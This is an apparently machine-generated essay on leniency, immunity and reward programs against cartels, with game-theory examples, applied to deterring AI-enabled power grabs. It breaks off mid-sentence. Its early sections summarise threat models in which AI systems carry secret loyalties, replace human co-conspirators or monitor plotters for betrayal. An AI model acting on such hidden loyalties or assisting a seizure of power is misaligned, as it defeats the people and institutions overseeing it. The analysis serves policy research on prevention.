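# Leniency, immunity and cooperation credit: offers to the first conspirator to defect, and their use against AI power grabs

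## What is offered to conspirators who defect, and why AI power grabs raise the question

Governments sometimes break up illegal groups by offering a member who reports the group freedom from punishment, a lighter sentence or money. Antitrust authorities do this routinely against cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree on prices instead of competing. Six truck makers that produced more than nine in every ten medium and heavy trucks sold in Europe formed one such cartel. One of them, MAN, revealed it to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, and paid no fine. The Commission fined the other five a total of €3.8 billion.

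The cartel began in January 1997, when senior managers of all six companies met in Brussels. Over the next 14 years the companies coordinated increases in their "gross list" prices, the factory prices that later adjustments start from. They also coordinated when to introduce the technology required by stricter emission standards and how to pass its cost on to customers. MAN's participation ended on 20 September 2010, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2017), and the Commission's inspectors made surprise visits in January 2011. In *Statement by Commissioner Vestager on fining Scania for participating in trucks cartel*, Margrethe Vestager (2017), then the competition commissioner, credited the leniency program with uncovering the cartel.

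The fines for the first five companies below come from the European Commission's *Commission fines truck producers € 2.93 billion for participating in a cartel* (2016). Scania refused to settle and appealed as far as the EU's highest court, which upheld its fine, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Cartel on the truck market* (2024).

| Company | Cut for cooperating | Fine (€ million) |
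| --- | --- | --- |
| MAN | 100% | 0 (avoided about 1,200) |
| Volvo/Renault | 40% | 670 |
| Daimler | 30% | 1,009 |
| Iveco | 10% | 495 |
| DAF | none | 753 |
| Scania | none | 881 |

MAN and Volvo/Renault both gave the Commission evidence, but MAN was the first reporter, meaning the first member to hand over usable evidence of the conspiracy. Volvo/Renault came second and received 60 percentage points less relief. A gap that large can set off a race to report, in which each member hurries because only the earliest gain much.

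The case is also slightly weaker evidence for the program than it looks. The rule that spared MAN a fine dated from 2006, so the cartel continued for more than three years while any member could have tried to claim immunity.

### Leniency, immunity, cooperation credit and reward

A leniency program is a published rule that waives or cuts penalties for a member of an illegal group who reports it and cooperates. Because the rule is published, every member knows the terms in advance and knows that the others know them.

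Immunity is a binding promise that takes one of two forms. Suppose a manager confesses to fixing prices. Immunity for the offence (called transactional immunity in American law) means that prosecutors cannot charge the manager with that price-fixing at all. Immunity for testimony (use immunity) only stops them from using the manager's own words and, in American federal law, leads that come from those words. They can still prosecute if a colleague's emails independently prove the same thing. The difference matters to a first reporter because the report itself gives investigators a reason to look further and the other conspirators a reason to talk.

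Even wide immunity covers only the liabilities it specifies. MAN escaped the Commission's fine, but truck buyers could still sue it for damages and use the Commission's decision as binding proof that the cartel existed.

Cooperation credit is a lighter charge or sentence in return for help against others. It usually comes after an arrest, when the person has already lost most of what they could have protected by staying silent. Prosecutors therefore use it mainly to convict the rest of a group they partly know about, whereas a leniency program can expose a group they didn't know existed.

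A reward is money paid on top of any relief from punishment. Immunity at best spares reporters all punishment, but they still lose the profits of the scheme. A reward can leave them better off than if the law had never touched them. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, cite US financial regulation, where paying informants a share of the fines appears to bring in substantially more good tips.

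Idowu and colleagues put leniency and whistleblowing into a single category, which works for many purposes, but innocent whistleblowers and guilty participants need different things. An accountant who comes across a cartel's spreadsheets has committed no offence, so a promise not to prosecute doesn't help. The accountant needs a safe way to report and protection from being sacked, which the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires member states to provide. A guilty participant may want those as well, but faces the worse problem that reporting the crime means confessing to it. Participants tend to be better witnesses because they sat in the meetings, but without immunity they have the strongest reason to stay quiet.

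### Why conspirators depend on trust

No court will enforce an agreement to commit a crime. If one truck maker had promised another to keep quiet and then gone to the Commission, the betrayed company could not have sued for breach of contract. Plotters against a state cannot enforce their agreements in court either. Each member must therefore have some other reason to stay silent, and a large part of it is the belief that the others will too.

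A toy example with two conspirators and invented numbers shows how much depends on that belief. The plot is worth 4 to each member if it stays secret, and the penalty is 10. If either member reports, the plot ends and both lose the gain. Baseline detection, the chance that the authorities discover and punish the plot when no member reports it, is zero. If both report, each has an even chance of being first. Someone who never joined gets 0. The table gives one member's payoff.

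| Offer to the first reporter | Partner silent: stay silent | Partner silent: report | Partner reports: stay silent | Partner reports: report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Immunity | 4 | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Immunity plus a reward of 6 | 4 | 6 | −10 | −2 |

With no offer, reporting never pays, and the two hardly need to trust each other.

Immunity only partly changes that. A member who expects the partner to keep quiet still does better by keeping quiet (4 against 0), but one who expects the partner to report does better by reporting too (−5 against −10). This makes it a coordination game, in which both members may stay silent or both may report, depending on what each expects the other to do. On these numbers, a member does better by taking the offer only if the chance of the partner reporting seems higher than 4 in 9, or about 44%.

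The reward of 6 turns the situation into a prisoner's dilemma. Each member now does better by reporting, getting 6 instead of 4 if the partner stays silent and −2 instead of −10 if the partner reports. Both therefore report and end up with −2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had stayed silent. Trust doesn't prevent this, because even a member who is certain that the partner will stay silent gains by reporting. A high enough baseline chance of detection also creates this dilemma, by making silence worth less.

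It is easy to talk as though every leniency program produced a prisoner's dilemma. Idowu and colleagues, who want to adapt leniency to groups of AI agents that collude, describe a "race to confess" and look for rules that make reporting the better choice regardless. That is a sensible design goal, but a real offer can fall short of it. The trucks cartel looks more like the immunity-only row, with six firms sitting on an unused offer for years until one moved. (Other explanations would fit as well. The managers at the meetings may have hidden them from their own companies' lawyers.)

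*Trust, Salience and Deterrence*, an economics paper on organized crime, draws the same distinction more generally. Law enforcement can make at least one member worse off for sticking to the crime, or it can leave the crime profitable but worsen what the paper calls the "Trust Problem", so that criminals can no longer be confident in their partners.

The distinction also affects whether a plot begins. Under immunity plus the reward, two people who both think ahead can foresee that they will end at −2, which is worse than the 0 they get by staying out, so they have no reason to start. Under immunity alone, joining is still worthwhile for people who trust each other enough. Immunity alone should therefore deter strangers and loose acquaintances but have little effect on a close-knit group, which is presumably what a careful plotter would recruit.

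### AI power grabs

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take control of a state, including an established democracy. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They worry most about the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. An AI power grab is an illegitimate seizure of political control of this kind.

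Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors. The first is *singular loyalty*, where AI systems take over the work of soldiers and civil servants and answer only to a single leader, who no longer has to worry that people will refuse an order. The second is *secret loyalty*, where a system appears to serve an institution but works for someone else, and passes this loyalty on to the systems it helps to build. The third is *exclusive access*, where only a few executives or officials can use the strongest AI. These factors can reinforce one another. For instance, a chief executive with exclusive access to AI that can do AI research would be well placed to plant secret loyalties that nobody else could find.

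Most of the remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups* concern the AI systems and who controls them: rules that forbid the systems to help with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, security measures that bind even senior executives, wider sharing of access. Davidson and colleagues also recommend whistleblower protections as a "failsafe", meaning secure reporting channels and a shield against retaliation. The main text has no proposal for an insider who has already taken part. (An insider here is anyone inside an AI company or government AI project who knows of the plan, guilty or not.)

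That omission may matter quite a lot, because such a plot would probably grow in small steps. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson conceded that it is hard to coordinate many people around something plainly evil. But coups do happen, and he said that they normally start with small steps through which the plotters show one another a growing commitment. At an AI company, an early step might be keeping quiet about an impressive new capability when the duty to disclose it is ambiguous. Another might be wording the rules for an AI's behaviour so that it ends up following a small group's instructions. Both steps have innocent explanations. Davidson cited Volkswagen as a precedent from business, where a team built software that made cars run cleanly during emissions tests and pollute on the road.

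An insider who has second thoughts late in such a sequence of small steps has already withheld information or signed something off, and may well fear prosecution. Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation doesn't address that fear, but immunity might. The small steps also discourage defection, because they build the conspirators' confidence in one another, which keeps the coordination game at the outcome where everyone stays silent.

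The question is whether promising immunity to the first insider who reports would make a planned AI power grab collapse, or stop it from ever starting. The toy example gives some reason for doubt. Control of a country is worth far more than a few years of high truck prices. If success is worth 95 to each plotter instead of 4, and everything else stays the same, a member offered only immunity will report only if they think the chance of betrayal is above 95%. Heavier penalties would lower that threshold, and a penalty of 190 would bring it back down to 50%. But plotters who win may never face a penalty, since they would control the courts.

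Immunity can only work against a plot that still needs people who know what they are helping with. Davidson worried about a plot involving only one human. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* likewise includes the possibility that powerful AI would largely remove the need for human allies. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that a small group might agree to let an AI monitor its members for signs of betrayal, which would replace the trust that conspirators otherwise have to build.

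Nobody has tested such a promise against an AI power grab, so the evidence must come from other conspiracies. Cartels provide the most data, although their members are companies and they never threaten the state that punishes them. Past plots against governments are more similar, but there are fewer of them and the records are worse.

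## How an offer to the first reporter changes each conspirator's choice

The toy example above assumed that the authorities catch everyone if someone reports and no one otherwise. In practice, investigations sometimes succeed without a report and sometimes fail even with one, and *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier, 2018) models both possibilities.

American regulators already vary the penalty for insider trading by who cooperates and when. In 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission charged Christopher Saridakis, an executive at GSI Commerce, and several others over tips to family and friends before eBay bought the company. Saridakis went to prison and paid a penalty of twice what the people he tipped had made. One accomplice had to give up his profits and pay a penalty of three times that amount, plus everything his own contacts had made. Another helped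 the prosecution and paid half of his profits. A third, who cooperated early, paid no penalty.

### A one-time crime by two people

In the model, two people decide whether to commit a crime that needs both of them. If they go ahead, each gains *b*. Each then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to report. Five numbers determine what that choice costs:

- *f* is the full fine.
- *p₀* is baseline detection.
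- *p₁* is the chance that the authorities catch a silent member once the other has reported. It is higher than *p₀* but below 1, because one person's evidence may not be enough.
- *r₁* and *r₂* are the shares of the fine that the first and second reporter pay. A share of 0 means full immunity and a share of 1 means no discount.

When the first reporter pays less than the second, nobody gains by waiting, so anyone who reports does so at once. If both members report, each has an even chance of being first, so each expects to pay the average of the two shares. The table gives one member's expected penalty.

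| | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay silent | *p₀* × *f* | *p₁* × *f* |
| Report | *r₁* × *f* | ½(*r₁* + *r₂*) × *f* |

The gain *b* doesn't appear because the crime is over, and in this model both members keep what they made from it.

If the partner stays silent, a member's best choice is to report when *r₁* is no higher than *p₀*. If the partner reports, the member's best choice is to report when the average of *r₁* and *r₂* is no higher than *p₁*. Landeo and Spier assume that a member who is indifferent reports. Each condition can hold or fail, so there are four cases.

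| | Average of *r₁* and *r₂* at or below *p₁* | Average of *r₁* and *r₂* above *p₁* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *r₁* at or below *p₀* | Both report | Exactly one reports |
| *r₁* above *p₀* | Both report or neither does | Neither reports |

In the least intuitive case, exactly one member reports. This happens when the first reporter's evidence is weak, so the partner would rather risk a conviction than report too and probably pay most of the fine.

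Now suppose the full fine is 100, conspirators have a 20% chance of being caught if no one reports, and a report raises a silent partner's chance to 70%. The next table compares three offers.

| Offer | Partner silent: stay silent | Partner silent: report | Partner reports: stay silent | Partner reports: report | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No leniency (*r₁* = 1, *r₂* = 1) | 20 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 20 (neither reports) |
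| Strong leniency (*r₁* = 0, *r₂* = 1) | 20 | 0 | 70 | 50 | 50 (both report) |
| Mild leniency (*r₁* = 0.3, *r₂* = 0.8) | 20 | 30 | 70 | 55 | 55 (both report) or 20 (neither does) |

With no leniency, a reporter pays the full 100 for certain, so both keep quiet.

Strong leniency makes reporting the better choice even if everyone else stays silent. Here, reporting cuts a member's average penalty from 20 to 0 if the partner stays silent and from 70 to 50 if the partner reports, so both report. Compared with both staying silent, this raises the average penalty from 20 to 50, because a one-in-five chance of detection becomes a certainty and only one of the two members gets the discount.

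Mild leniency makes reporting the better choice only for a member who expects the partner to report. That member faces a penalty of 55 for reporting and 70 for staying silent, while a member who trusts the partner faces 30 for reporting and 20 for staying silent. The offer therefore has no effect when members trust each other, and when they don't, it produces a slightly higher penalty than the strong offer.

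The expected penalty also determines whether the crime happens, because people take part only if they would gain more than that penalty. In the example, strong leniency deters anyone who would gain between 20 and 50. People who would gain more than 50 still take part, and then each try to confess first.

### Trust, distrust and the size of the group

Game theorists have two standard ways to guess which outcome prevails under mild leniency. One, Pareto dominance, picks the outcome that is better for everyone, which here is mutual silence, since both conspirators would rather pay 20 than 55. This guess is reasonable for people who know and trust each other.

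The risk-dominant choice is the one with the lower average loss for a member who has no idea what the partner will do and treats it as a coin flip. The average loss is 45 for silence (halfway between 20 and 70) and 42.5 for reporting (halfway between 30 and 55), so reporting is slightly better. A member does better by reporting whenever they think the partner is more than 40% likely to report.

Landeo and Spier work out the best offer under each assumption. If distrust prevails, the authority in the example should charge the first reporter about 27% of the fine and the second all of it, for an expected penalty of 63. If trust prevails, that offer fails, and the authority has to cut the first reporter's share to 20%, the same as the baseline detection rate, which lowers the expected penalty to 60. Both offers work better than full immunity, which gives the first reporter more than is needed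 to get a report. *Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier 2018) tested the game in a laboratory, where most participants followed risk dominance.

The offer's effect also depends on the strength of the first reporter's evidence. Suppose a report raises the chance of catching a silent partner only to 40%. If the first reporter gets full immunity and the second gets no reduction, only one of them reports. The reporter pays nothing and the partner expects to pay 40, for an average of 20. The crime comes to light, but people deciding whether to commit it face the same expected penalty as if there were no program. Charging the first reporter 20% of the full penalty and the second 60% makes both report and doubles the average to 40.

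All of this assumes that conspirators keep their gains, which makes sense for a finished crime. In an unfinished plot, as in the toy example, a member who reports also loses the gain. If the numbers in the table stay the same but each member loses a gain of 50 when anyone reports or the authorities find out, silence is worth 20 to a member who trusts the partner (an 80% chance of gaining 50, minus an expected fine of 20), while reporting with full immunity is worth 0. A member who expects the partner to report still does better by reporting. So full immunity, which was strong leniency for the finished crime, is only mild leniency for the unfinished one. Once the gain passes 25, the offer is strong only if it includes a reward, which must exceed 20 when the gain is 50.

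Landeo and Spier find that each member's expected penalty rises as the group grows, because every extra member is another possible source of evidence against the rest. Suppose baseline detection is still 20% and each report has a one-in-four chance of producing the evidence that convicts the members who stay silent. Under the best possible offer, each member's expected penalty is then 40 in a group of two, 55 in a group of three and about 66 in a group of four.

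Reaching an average of 55 with three members requires offering something to all of them, with shares of 20%, 60% and 85%. If only the first reporter gets a discount, just one member reports and the average is 33. The calculation also assumes that each member knows enough to incriminate the others. Organizers could weaken the effect by keeping recruits from knowing about one another.

A penalty that grows with the size of the group gives people a reason to keep the group small or act alone. With baseline detection at 20%, someone acting alone faces an expected penalty of 20, while each member of a pair could face one as high as 60. Landeo and Spier treat a shift to solo crime as an improvement if the solo crime does less harm. It probably does in most financial fraud, but this is much less clear for a seizure of power in which AI replaces human partners.

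### Conspiracies that go on for years

Cartel members deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish betrayal in a way that one-time partners can't. If a firm secretly undercuts the agreed price, the others can stop cooperating and go back to competing. A cartel holds together when each firm expects to earn more by continuing to cooperate than by betraying the others once and competing afterward.

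Some cartels form and only later use a leniency program, as the truck makers did. Early models of leniency could not explain this because they assumed a fixed chance of conviction. If reporting is worthwhile in the cartel's fifth year, it would also have been worthwhile in the first, so firms that think ahead would never form the cartel. Harrington (2008), in *Optimal Corporate Leniency Programs*, therefore lets the chance of conviction vary. In any year there may or may not be an investigation. If there is one, the firms learn how strong the case is before they decide whether to keep colluding and whether to apply for leniency. Only the first applicant gets a reduced fine, and any application leads to the conviction of the whole cartel.

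In this model, leniency affects a cartel in three ways. One is what Harrington calls the Deviator Amnesty Effect. Without a leniency program, a firm that undercuts its partners gains sales but may still be fined for having colluded. With a program, it can apply for leniency at the same moment it cuts its price, so cheating becomes more profitable and the cartel less stable.

Leniency can make a cartel more attractive by lowering the penalty its members expect, which is called the Cartel Amnesty Effect. If two firms each face a fine of 100 and the authority has a 90% chance of winning its case, each firm expects to pay 90 without a leniency program. If the first applicant gets full immunity, both apply, each has an even chance of being first, and the expected penalty falls to 50. Firms can foresee this when they decide whether to keep colluding. The program works like insurance, because it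 reduces their expected losses in the years when conviction is most likely. Landeo and Spier find a similar problem in one-time crimes. If the partners learn the true chance of detection only after the crime, they can stay silent when it is low and report when it is high, which weakens deterrence.

The Race to the Courthouse Effect works against the insurance. If the authority has a weak case, with a 30% chance of success, and a lone applicant would pay 40, two firms that trust each other won't apply, and each expects to pay 30. If the lone applicant's fine is cut to 20, each firm does better by applying even if the other doesn't. Both therefore apply, conviction is certain, and each expects to pay 60, twice as much as under the less generous offer.

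Whether more generosity weakens a cartel depends on how generous the program already is. When it waives most of the fine, a firm that cheats on price will also apply for leniency. Harrington finds that this temptation generally outweighs the insurance value, so extra generosity weakens the cartel. When the program waives little, a cheating firm doesn't apply. Only the insurance and the race then matter, and a little more generosity could strengthen or weaken the cartel. Partial leniency is best in some versions of the model, but under conditions that Harrington considers plausible, the authority should waive the whole fine for the first firm and nothing for the rest. It should refuse amnesty when its own case is strong enough, but never when its chance of winning without an insider is below half.

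The model starts with a cartel already in place, so its results are about what makes a conspiracy collapse and only indirectly about whether one forms.

### Fear of prosecution and fear of pre-emption

In the 2008 model, all the firms know equally well how strong the case is, so either all of them apply or none do. In practice, one firm usually applies alone and surprises the others. Harrington's *Corporate Leniency Programs When Firms Have Private Information* (2013) explains this by assuming that each firm has its own information about how strong the case is.

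One firm may know more than its partners about the risk of being caught. Some cartels come to light when a customer complains, and different firms have different customers. A company may also belong to two cartels and learn that investigators have found one of them. Archer Daniels Midland, for example, fixed prices for both citric acid and sodium gluconate, and the citric acid investigation led the US authorities to the sodium gluconate cartel. Its partners there probably had less warning. Even after raids on every firm, each knows best what investigators took from its own offices.

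A firm then has two reasons to apply. It may fear that the authority will win without help from any member (fear of prosecution), and it may fear that another member will report first (fear of pre-emption). A firm that thinks the authority has no chance of winning may still fear pre-emption, because another member may have seen evidence that the case is stronger.

Harrington shows that if leniency is generous enough, this second fear makes both firms apply for it, whatever information they have, even if the program doesn't waive the whole fine. A firm stays silent only if its own information is very reassuring. The more generous the program, the more reassuring that information has to be, and the less likely the partner is to have equally reassuring information. The partner will therefore probably apply, so silence is dangerous even for a firm with nothing to fear from the authority.

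Harrington illustrates this with an example in which the chance of conviction is the sum of two clues. Each clue is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 percentage points, and each firm sees only one. A program that waives somewhat more than 42% of the fine makes both firms apply for leniency every time. If the program waives at least 28.5%, conviction is more likely than it would be if both firms saw both clues. He concludes that an authority with a reasonably generous program shouldn't tell the members of a cartel what it found at each other's offices.

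Firms' reactions to each other amplify the effect of tougher enforcement. If the authority becomes more likely to win cases on its own, one firm is more inclined to apply. Its partner realizes this and becomes more inclined to apply too, which gives the first firm another reason to do so. The same loop can weaken a program if applications take up so much of an authority's time that it investigates little else.

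Fear of pre-emption depends on some fear of prosecution. If everyone knew that the authority could never convict without a report, firms that trust each other would have no reason to report or to expect their partners to. Harrington acknowledges that people in experiments sometimes report even then. The result is still worrying when applied to plots whose members expect to end up in charge of the prosecutors.

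### Paying the first reporter

A reward can persuade a member who feels neither fear to report. Spagnolo argues in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* for paying the first reporter out of the other members' fines. He says the survey reflects his own strong views.

Spagnolo starts from the premise that a cartel must be profitable after expected penalties and that each member must prefer loyalty to betrayal. Traditional enforcement tries to make cartels unprofitable, which takes very heavy fines or many investigators. Making betrayal attractive takes less of either, because a member can gain by betraying a cartel that is still very profitable as a whole. The temptation is greatest when one person gets the entire benefit, so only the first reporter should be paid. Spagnolo finds that even without a reward, leniency makes an illegal agreement riskier to join, and more so if only the first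 reporter qualifies.

Paying the reward out of the other members' fines costs taxpayers nothing. It also limits the reward to what the rest of the group pays, so a group can't make money overall by confessing. In the trucks cartel, MAN would have received at most €3.8 billion, on top of the fine it avoided.

Spagnolo finds that with high enough fines, such a reward could deter every cartel without any investigations. In the toy example, the reward of 6 had this effect with baseline detection at zero, and a fine of 10 on the partner would have paid for it.

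A reward funded by a group's fines can be no larger than their total, which depends on what the members own. Funding rewards this way looks well suited to price-fixing, but it could fail against a plot whose prize is worth far more than the plotters' wealth.

Very large rewards can reduce the penalty that colluding firms expect to pay. *On the Design of Leniency Programs* (Chen and Rey, 2012) considers firms that collude, report themselves, and then start again. Suppose two firms each face a fine of 100 and a 20% chance of being caught if neither reports. If they both report every time, one collects the reward and the other pays the fine, so on average each pays half the difference between the fine and the reward. Once the reward passes 60, that is less than the 20 each would expect to pay by keeping quiet. Capping the reward at the partner's fine of 100 stops the firms from making money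 overall by confessing, but they can still reduce their expected penalty to zero.

This danger shouldn't matter much when a confession ends the conspiracy permanently. Chen and Rey expect an authority to watch an exposed industry closely, which would make it hard for firms to collude again for some time. They conclude that offering some leniency before an investigation is always worthwhile, and that restricting it to the first informant is useful.

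*The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels* (Aubert, Rey and Kovacic, 2005) proposes paying employees as well as firms to report cartels. A firm that reports gives up all its future cartel profits, so the reward it needs can be enormous and grows without limit as the firm puts more weight on the future. An employee mainly risks a job and a career, and compensating for that loss usually costs far less.

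The authority pays a bounty only to the first employee who reports the cartel, but the firm has to buy the silence of every employee who could. The firm's cost therefore grows with the number of people who know, while the authority's promise stays the same. If 20 employees know and the bounty is worth €5 million after allowing for any retaliation the employee expects, silence costs the firm the equivalent of €100 million.

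Bounties work best alongside immunity for the firm. When employees stay for their whole careers, a bounty alone makes a cartel less profitable but no less stable, because a firm that cheats on its partners still has to pay its own staff to keep quiet. If the firm can get immunity, it can cheat, confess and stop paying them. Aubert and colleagues show that the cartel breaks down once the bounty times the number of informed employees exceeds the reward the firm would have needed in order to confess. For example, if the firm would have needed €100 million and 20 employees know about the cartel, a bounty of just over €5 million is enough.

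Aubert and colleagues expect firms to respond to bounties by replacing staff less often, so that fewer people learn the secret. Firms would presumably also tell fewer people in the first place. But a bounty gives employees a reason to collect and keep evidence.

### When the chance to report holds a deal together

In the cases discussed so far, the option to report makes conspirators less able to rely on each other. *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions* (Buccirossi and Spagnolo, 2005) shows that it can make them more able to do so when one partner has to carry out their side of the deal before the other.

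The main example is a bribe. Suppose an entrepreneur pays an official 50 for an illegal favour worth 200. There is a 20% chance that auditors will look into the deal, and if they find evidence, each side pays a fine of 100 and loses its gains. Without leniency, the official can take the money and do nothing. The entrepreneur could report the official, but would then pay the full 100, whereas keeping quiet costs only 20 on average. The entrepreneur can see in advance that a threat to report would be empty, and so never pays the bribe.

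Now suppose that anyone who reports pays only 10. A cheated entrepreneur would rather report and pay 10 than keep quiet and expect to pay 20, so the threat to report is credible. The official expects to come out 20 ahead by doing the favour, but would lose the bribe and another 100 by doing nothing, and so does the favour. Afterwards the entrepreneur won't want to report, because that would mean giving up the 200. Leniency therefore makes possible a crime that the two could not otherwise have trusted each other to complete.

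For this to work, both sides need proof, so they create some, perhaps by signing a document or taking photographs. Buccirossi and Spagnolo compare this evidence to a hostage, because it has no value in itself but lets the entrepreneur punish the official. Creating it is risky, since auditors might find it too.

Buccirossi and Spagnolo call this kind of leniency "moderate", meaning anything short of a reward. That includes full immunity, even where it would count as strong leniency in Landeo and Spier's model. Similarly, Spagnolo finds that several companies rigging a one-off auction can use the threat of reporting to stop one another from underbidding.

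A plot against a state could involve the same kind of exchange, for instance if an official has to disable a safeguard before receiving a promised post. If the leader then broke the promise, immunity might let the official retaliate by reporting the plot, provided that the leader didn't yet control the courts. The official would therefore have more reason to take part.

A large enough reward removes the problem, because neither side can then trust the other to stay quiet even when the deal goes to plan. In the bribery example, the official expects to make 20 by doing the favour. With a reward of 25, the official does better by taking the bribe and reporting it, even though the authorities confiscate the bribe, so the entrepreneur would be foolish to pay. But with a bribe of 100, the official would expect to make 60 by doing the favour, and a reward of 25 would no longer be enough.

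## How antitrust leniency and reward programs operate

In the models above, an offer to the first reporter is simply the share of the fine that the authority waives. Actual offers also come with a list of conditions, and a company's lawyers have to judge whether the company meets them now and will still meet them when the investigation ends, possibly years later.

The American program is the oldest. The Justice Department sets out the current conditions in *7-3.000*, the part of its manual for prosecutors that covers criminal antitrust cases. A company that meets them faces no criminal charges for the cartel.

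### One application, from first call to final letter

Suppose a lawyer at a packaging company finds emails in which its sales director agrees on prices with a counterpart at a rival company. The lawyer doesn't know how long this has gone on or who else took part, and finding out could take months. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division therefore offers companies a marker, a confirmation that holds their place in line for leniency while their lawyers investigate.

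To get a marker, the lawyer contacts the division by email or voicemail, as the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Leniency Policy* (2025) instructs. The lawyer has to name the client, say roughly what it seems to have done, and identify the product precisely enough for the division to check whether another company has already come forward. At this stage, the lawyer needs only some sign of a crime. A first marker commonly lasts about 30 days, and the division can extend it.

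While the packaging company holds the marker, no other company can get one for the same cartel. Even if the rival's lawyer calls a day later with much better evidence, the rival is still second. The companies are therefore racing to make a phone call, which either can do on little more than a suspicion. That should strengthen the fear of pre-emption, since each company knows how quickly the other could move.

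The packaging company must now give the division enough evidence to issue a conditional leniency letter. It must confess as a company (isolated confessions by a few managers aren't enough) and cooperate fully throughout the investigation. It must also use its best efforts to compensate victims, repair the harm and improve its internal controls. The division normally issues the final letter only after it has finished investigating and prosecuting everyone else.

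Until then, the division can withdraw its promise. Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping company, received a conditional letter in 2003. The division withdrew it the next year, alleging that the company had continued to collude after its lawyer discovered the cartel, and later obtained an indictment. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2007, finding that Stolt-Nielsen had kept its side of the agreement, but by then the company had gone more than three years without the protection it had confessed to get.

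How much protection employees get depends on when the company applies. If the division has no investigation open and has heard nothing about the cartel from anyone else, the company can apply for Type A leniency. This automatically protects its current directors, officers and employees if they cooperate, but it does not automatically protect former ones.

Type B covers companies that miss those conditions, usually because an investigation has already begun. The company must still be the first to qualify, and the division must not yet have evidence that would probably convict the company. The division also considers whether leniency would be unfair to others, given the company's role, criminal record and timing. It has discretion over whether to protect employees. Harrington's 2008 model supports refusing amnesty when the case is already strong, but it assumes that firms know how strong the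 case is, which real applicants have to guess.

The rival that called second can't get leniency unless the first application fails. It can plead guilty and negotiate a smaller fine in return for evidence, but the division publishes no fixed discount for this. If it also reports a separate cartel that the division didn't know about, it can get leniency for that cartel and a further cut in its fine for the original one. This is called Leniency Plus.

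The rival's managers may lose more than the rival does. The Justice Department typically seeks prison for individuals convicted of antitrust crimes, with a legal maximum of ten years. Outside the leniency program, the Antitrust Division protects individuals in a deal with their company only in extraordinary circumstances, and its head must personally approve this in writing. If two sales directors exchanged the same emails, one could therefore go to prison while the other is never charged, depending on whose company called first.

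### How the American policy reached this form

The division adopted its first leniency policy in 1978. Under it, prosecutors could refuse leniency to a company that confessed, even if the company had done everything they wanted, and a company could not apply once an investigation had begun.

In its 1993 revision, the Justice Department replaced that discretion with a commitment that leniency "will be granted" to a company that reports before an investigation begins and meets six conditions. The revision also made leniency possible after an investigation had opened, limited it to one company per cartel, and gave employees the automatic protection described above. The department added a leniency policy for individuals in 1994.

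The one-time crime in the previous section shows why the commitment matters. With a fine of 100, silence costs a member who trusts the partner 20 on average, while reporting with certain immunity costs nothing. But if the member thinks prosecutors will honour the request only 70% of the time, and that a refusal means paying the full fine, reporting costs 30 on average. Silence is then the better choice, so doubt about the prosecutors has turned strong leniency into mild leniency. With these numbers, the member must be at least 80% confident of getting immunity for reporting to be worthwhile.

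A company guaranteed immunity from prosecution could still be sued by the cartel's victims, and its confession would make their case much easier to win. American cartel victims can normally recover three times their losses, and they can collect the full amount from any one member. If three companies each overcharged their own customers by $10 million, the total harm would be $30 million and the tripled damages would be $90 million. One company could have to pay all of it, with no right to recover a share from the other two.

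Congress reduced this risk in the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004. A company that receives leniency and cooperates satisfactorily with the victims in their lawsuit owes only the actual damage from its own sales, which is $10 million in the example. The other two companies remain liable for the rest, including the tripling. The same law raised the maximum prison term from three years to ten and the maximum corporate fine from $10 million to $100 million. Because the law both reduced the damages a company owes after reporting and made staying silent riskier, it would be hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

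After 1993, the policy itself did not change until 2022, according to *Antitrust Division Updates Enhancing Accessibility* (Price and Burnham, 2022). Under the 1993 text, a company that discovered its part in a cartel had to act promptly to end it. Since April 2022, it has also had to report the cartel promptly. In the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers*, Jonathan Kanter, then head of the division, warned boards against "sitting on their hands."

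Before this change, a company could quietly leave the cartel and apply for leniency only if an investigation seemed close. Such waiting weakens deterrence in Landeo and Spier's model, and the new duty discourages it.

But it could also discourage some reports. A company whose lawyers have known about a cartel for a year may have lost its chance of leniency, which leaves it with less reason to confess than under the old rule. The division reduces this effect by dating discovery from when the board or the company's lawyers learn of the cartel, however long the managers who ran it have known.

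### Companies that coerced others or led the cartel

The current text excludes a company or individual that coerced another party to take part in the cartel, or that clearly was "the leader or originator" of it. The division has interpreted the leader exclusion to disqualify only a single ringleader. If two companies organized the cartel together, neither is *the* leader, and either can still apply.

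Denying immunity to ringleaders can discourage other conspirators from reporting, although it seems fair when the others might not have committed the crime without the leader. A leader who can't get leniency is less likely to report, so the others have less reason to try to report first. Under the mild offer from the previous section, the first reporter faced a penalty of 30 and the second 80, and two conspirators who distrusted each other might both have accepted. If one of them is the acknowledged leader and would face the full 100 for reporting, that person stays silent whatever the other does. The follower then has no reason to fear that the leader will report first and does better by staying silent too, with a penalty of 20 instead of 30, so the offer leads neither of them to report.

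A strong offer still works. The follower reports and pays nothing, while the leader expects to pay 70, up from 50 when both could apply. This makes leading a cartel less attractive and following one safer. Excluding the leader therefore looks most useful where few people are willing to organize the crime, and most harmful where the offer depends on mutual suspicion. The narrow reading limits the harm in ordinary cartels, where companies of similar size often share the organizing, but it would help much less in a group with one obvious leader.

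### The European Union's graded reductions

The European Commission offers more to the companies that come later. Under its 2006 notice, full immunity goes to the first company whose evidence allows the Commission to carry out a targeted inspection or prove the cartel. After that, a company can still reduce its fine if it adds significantly to what the Commission already has:

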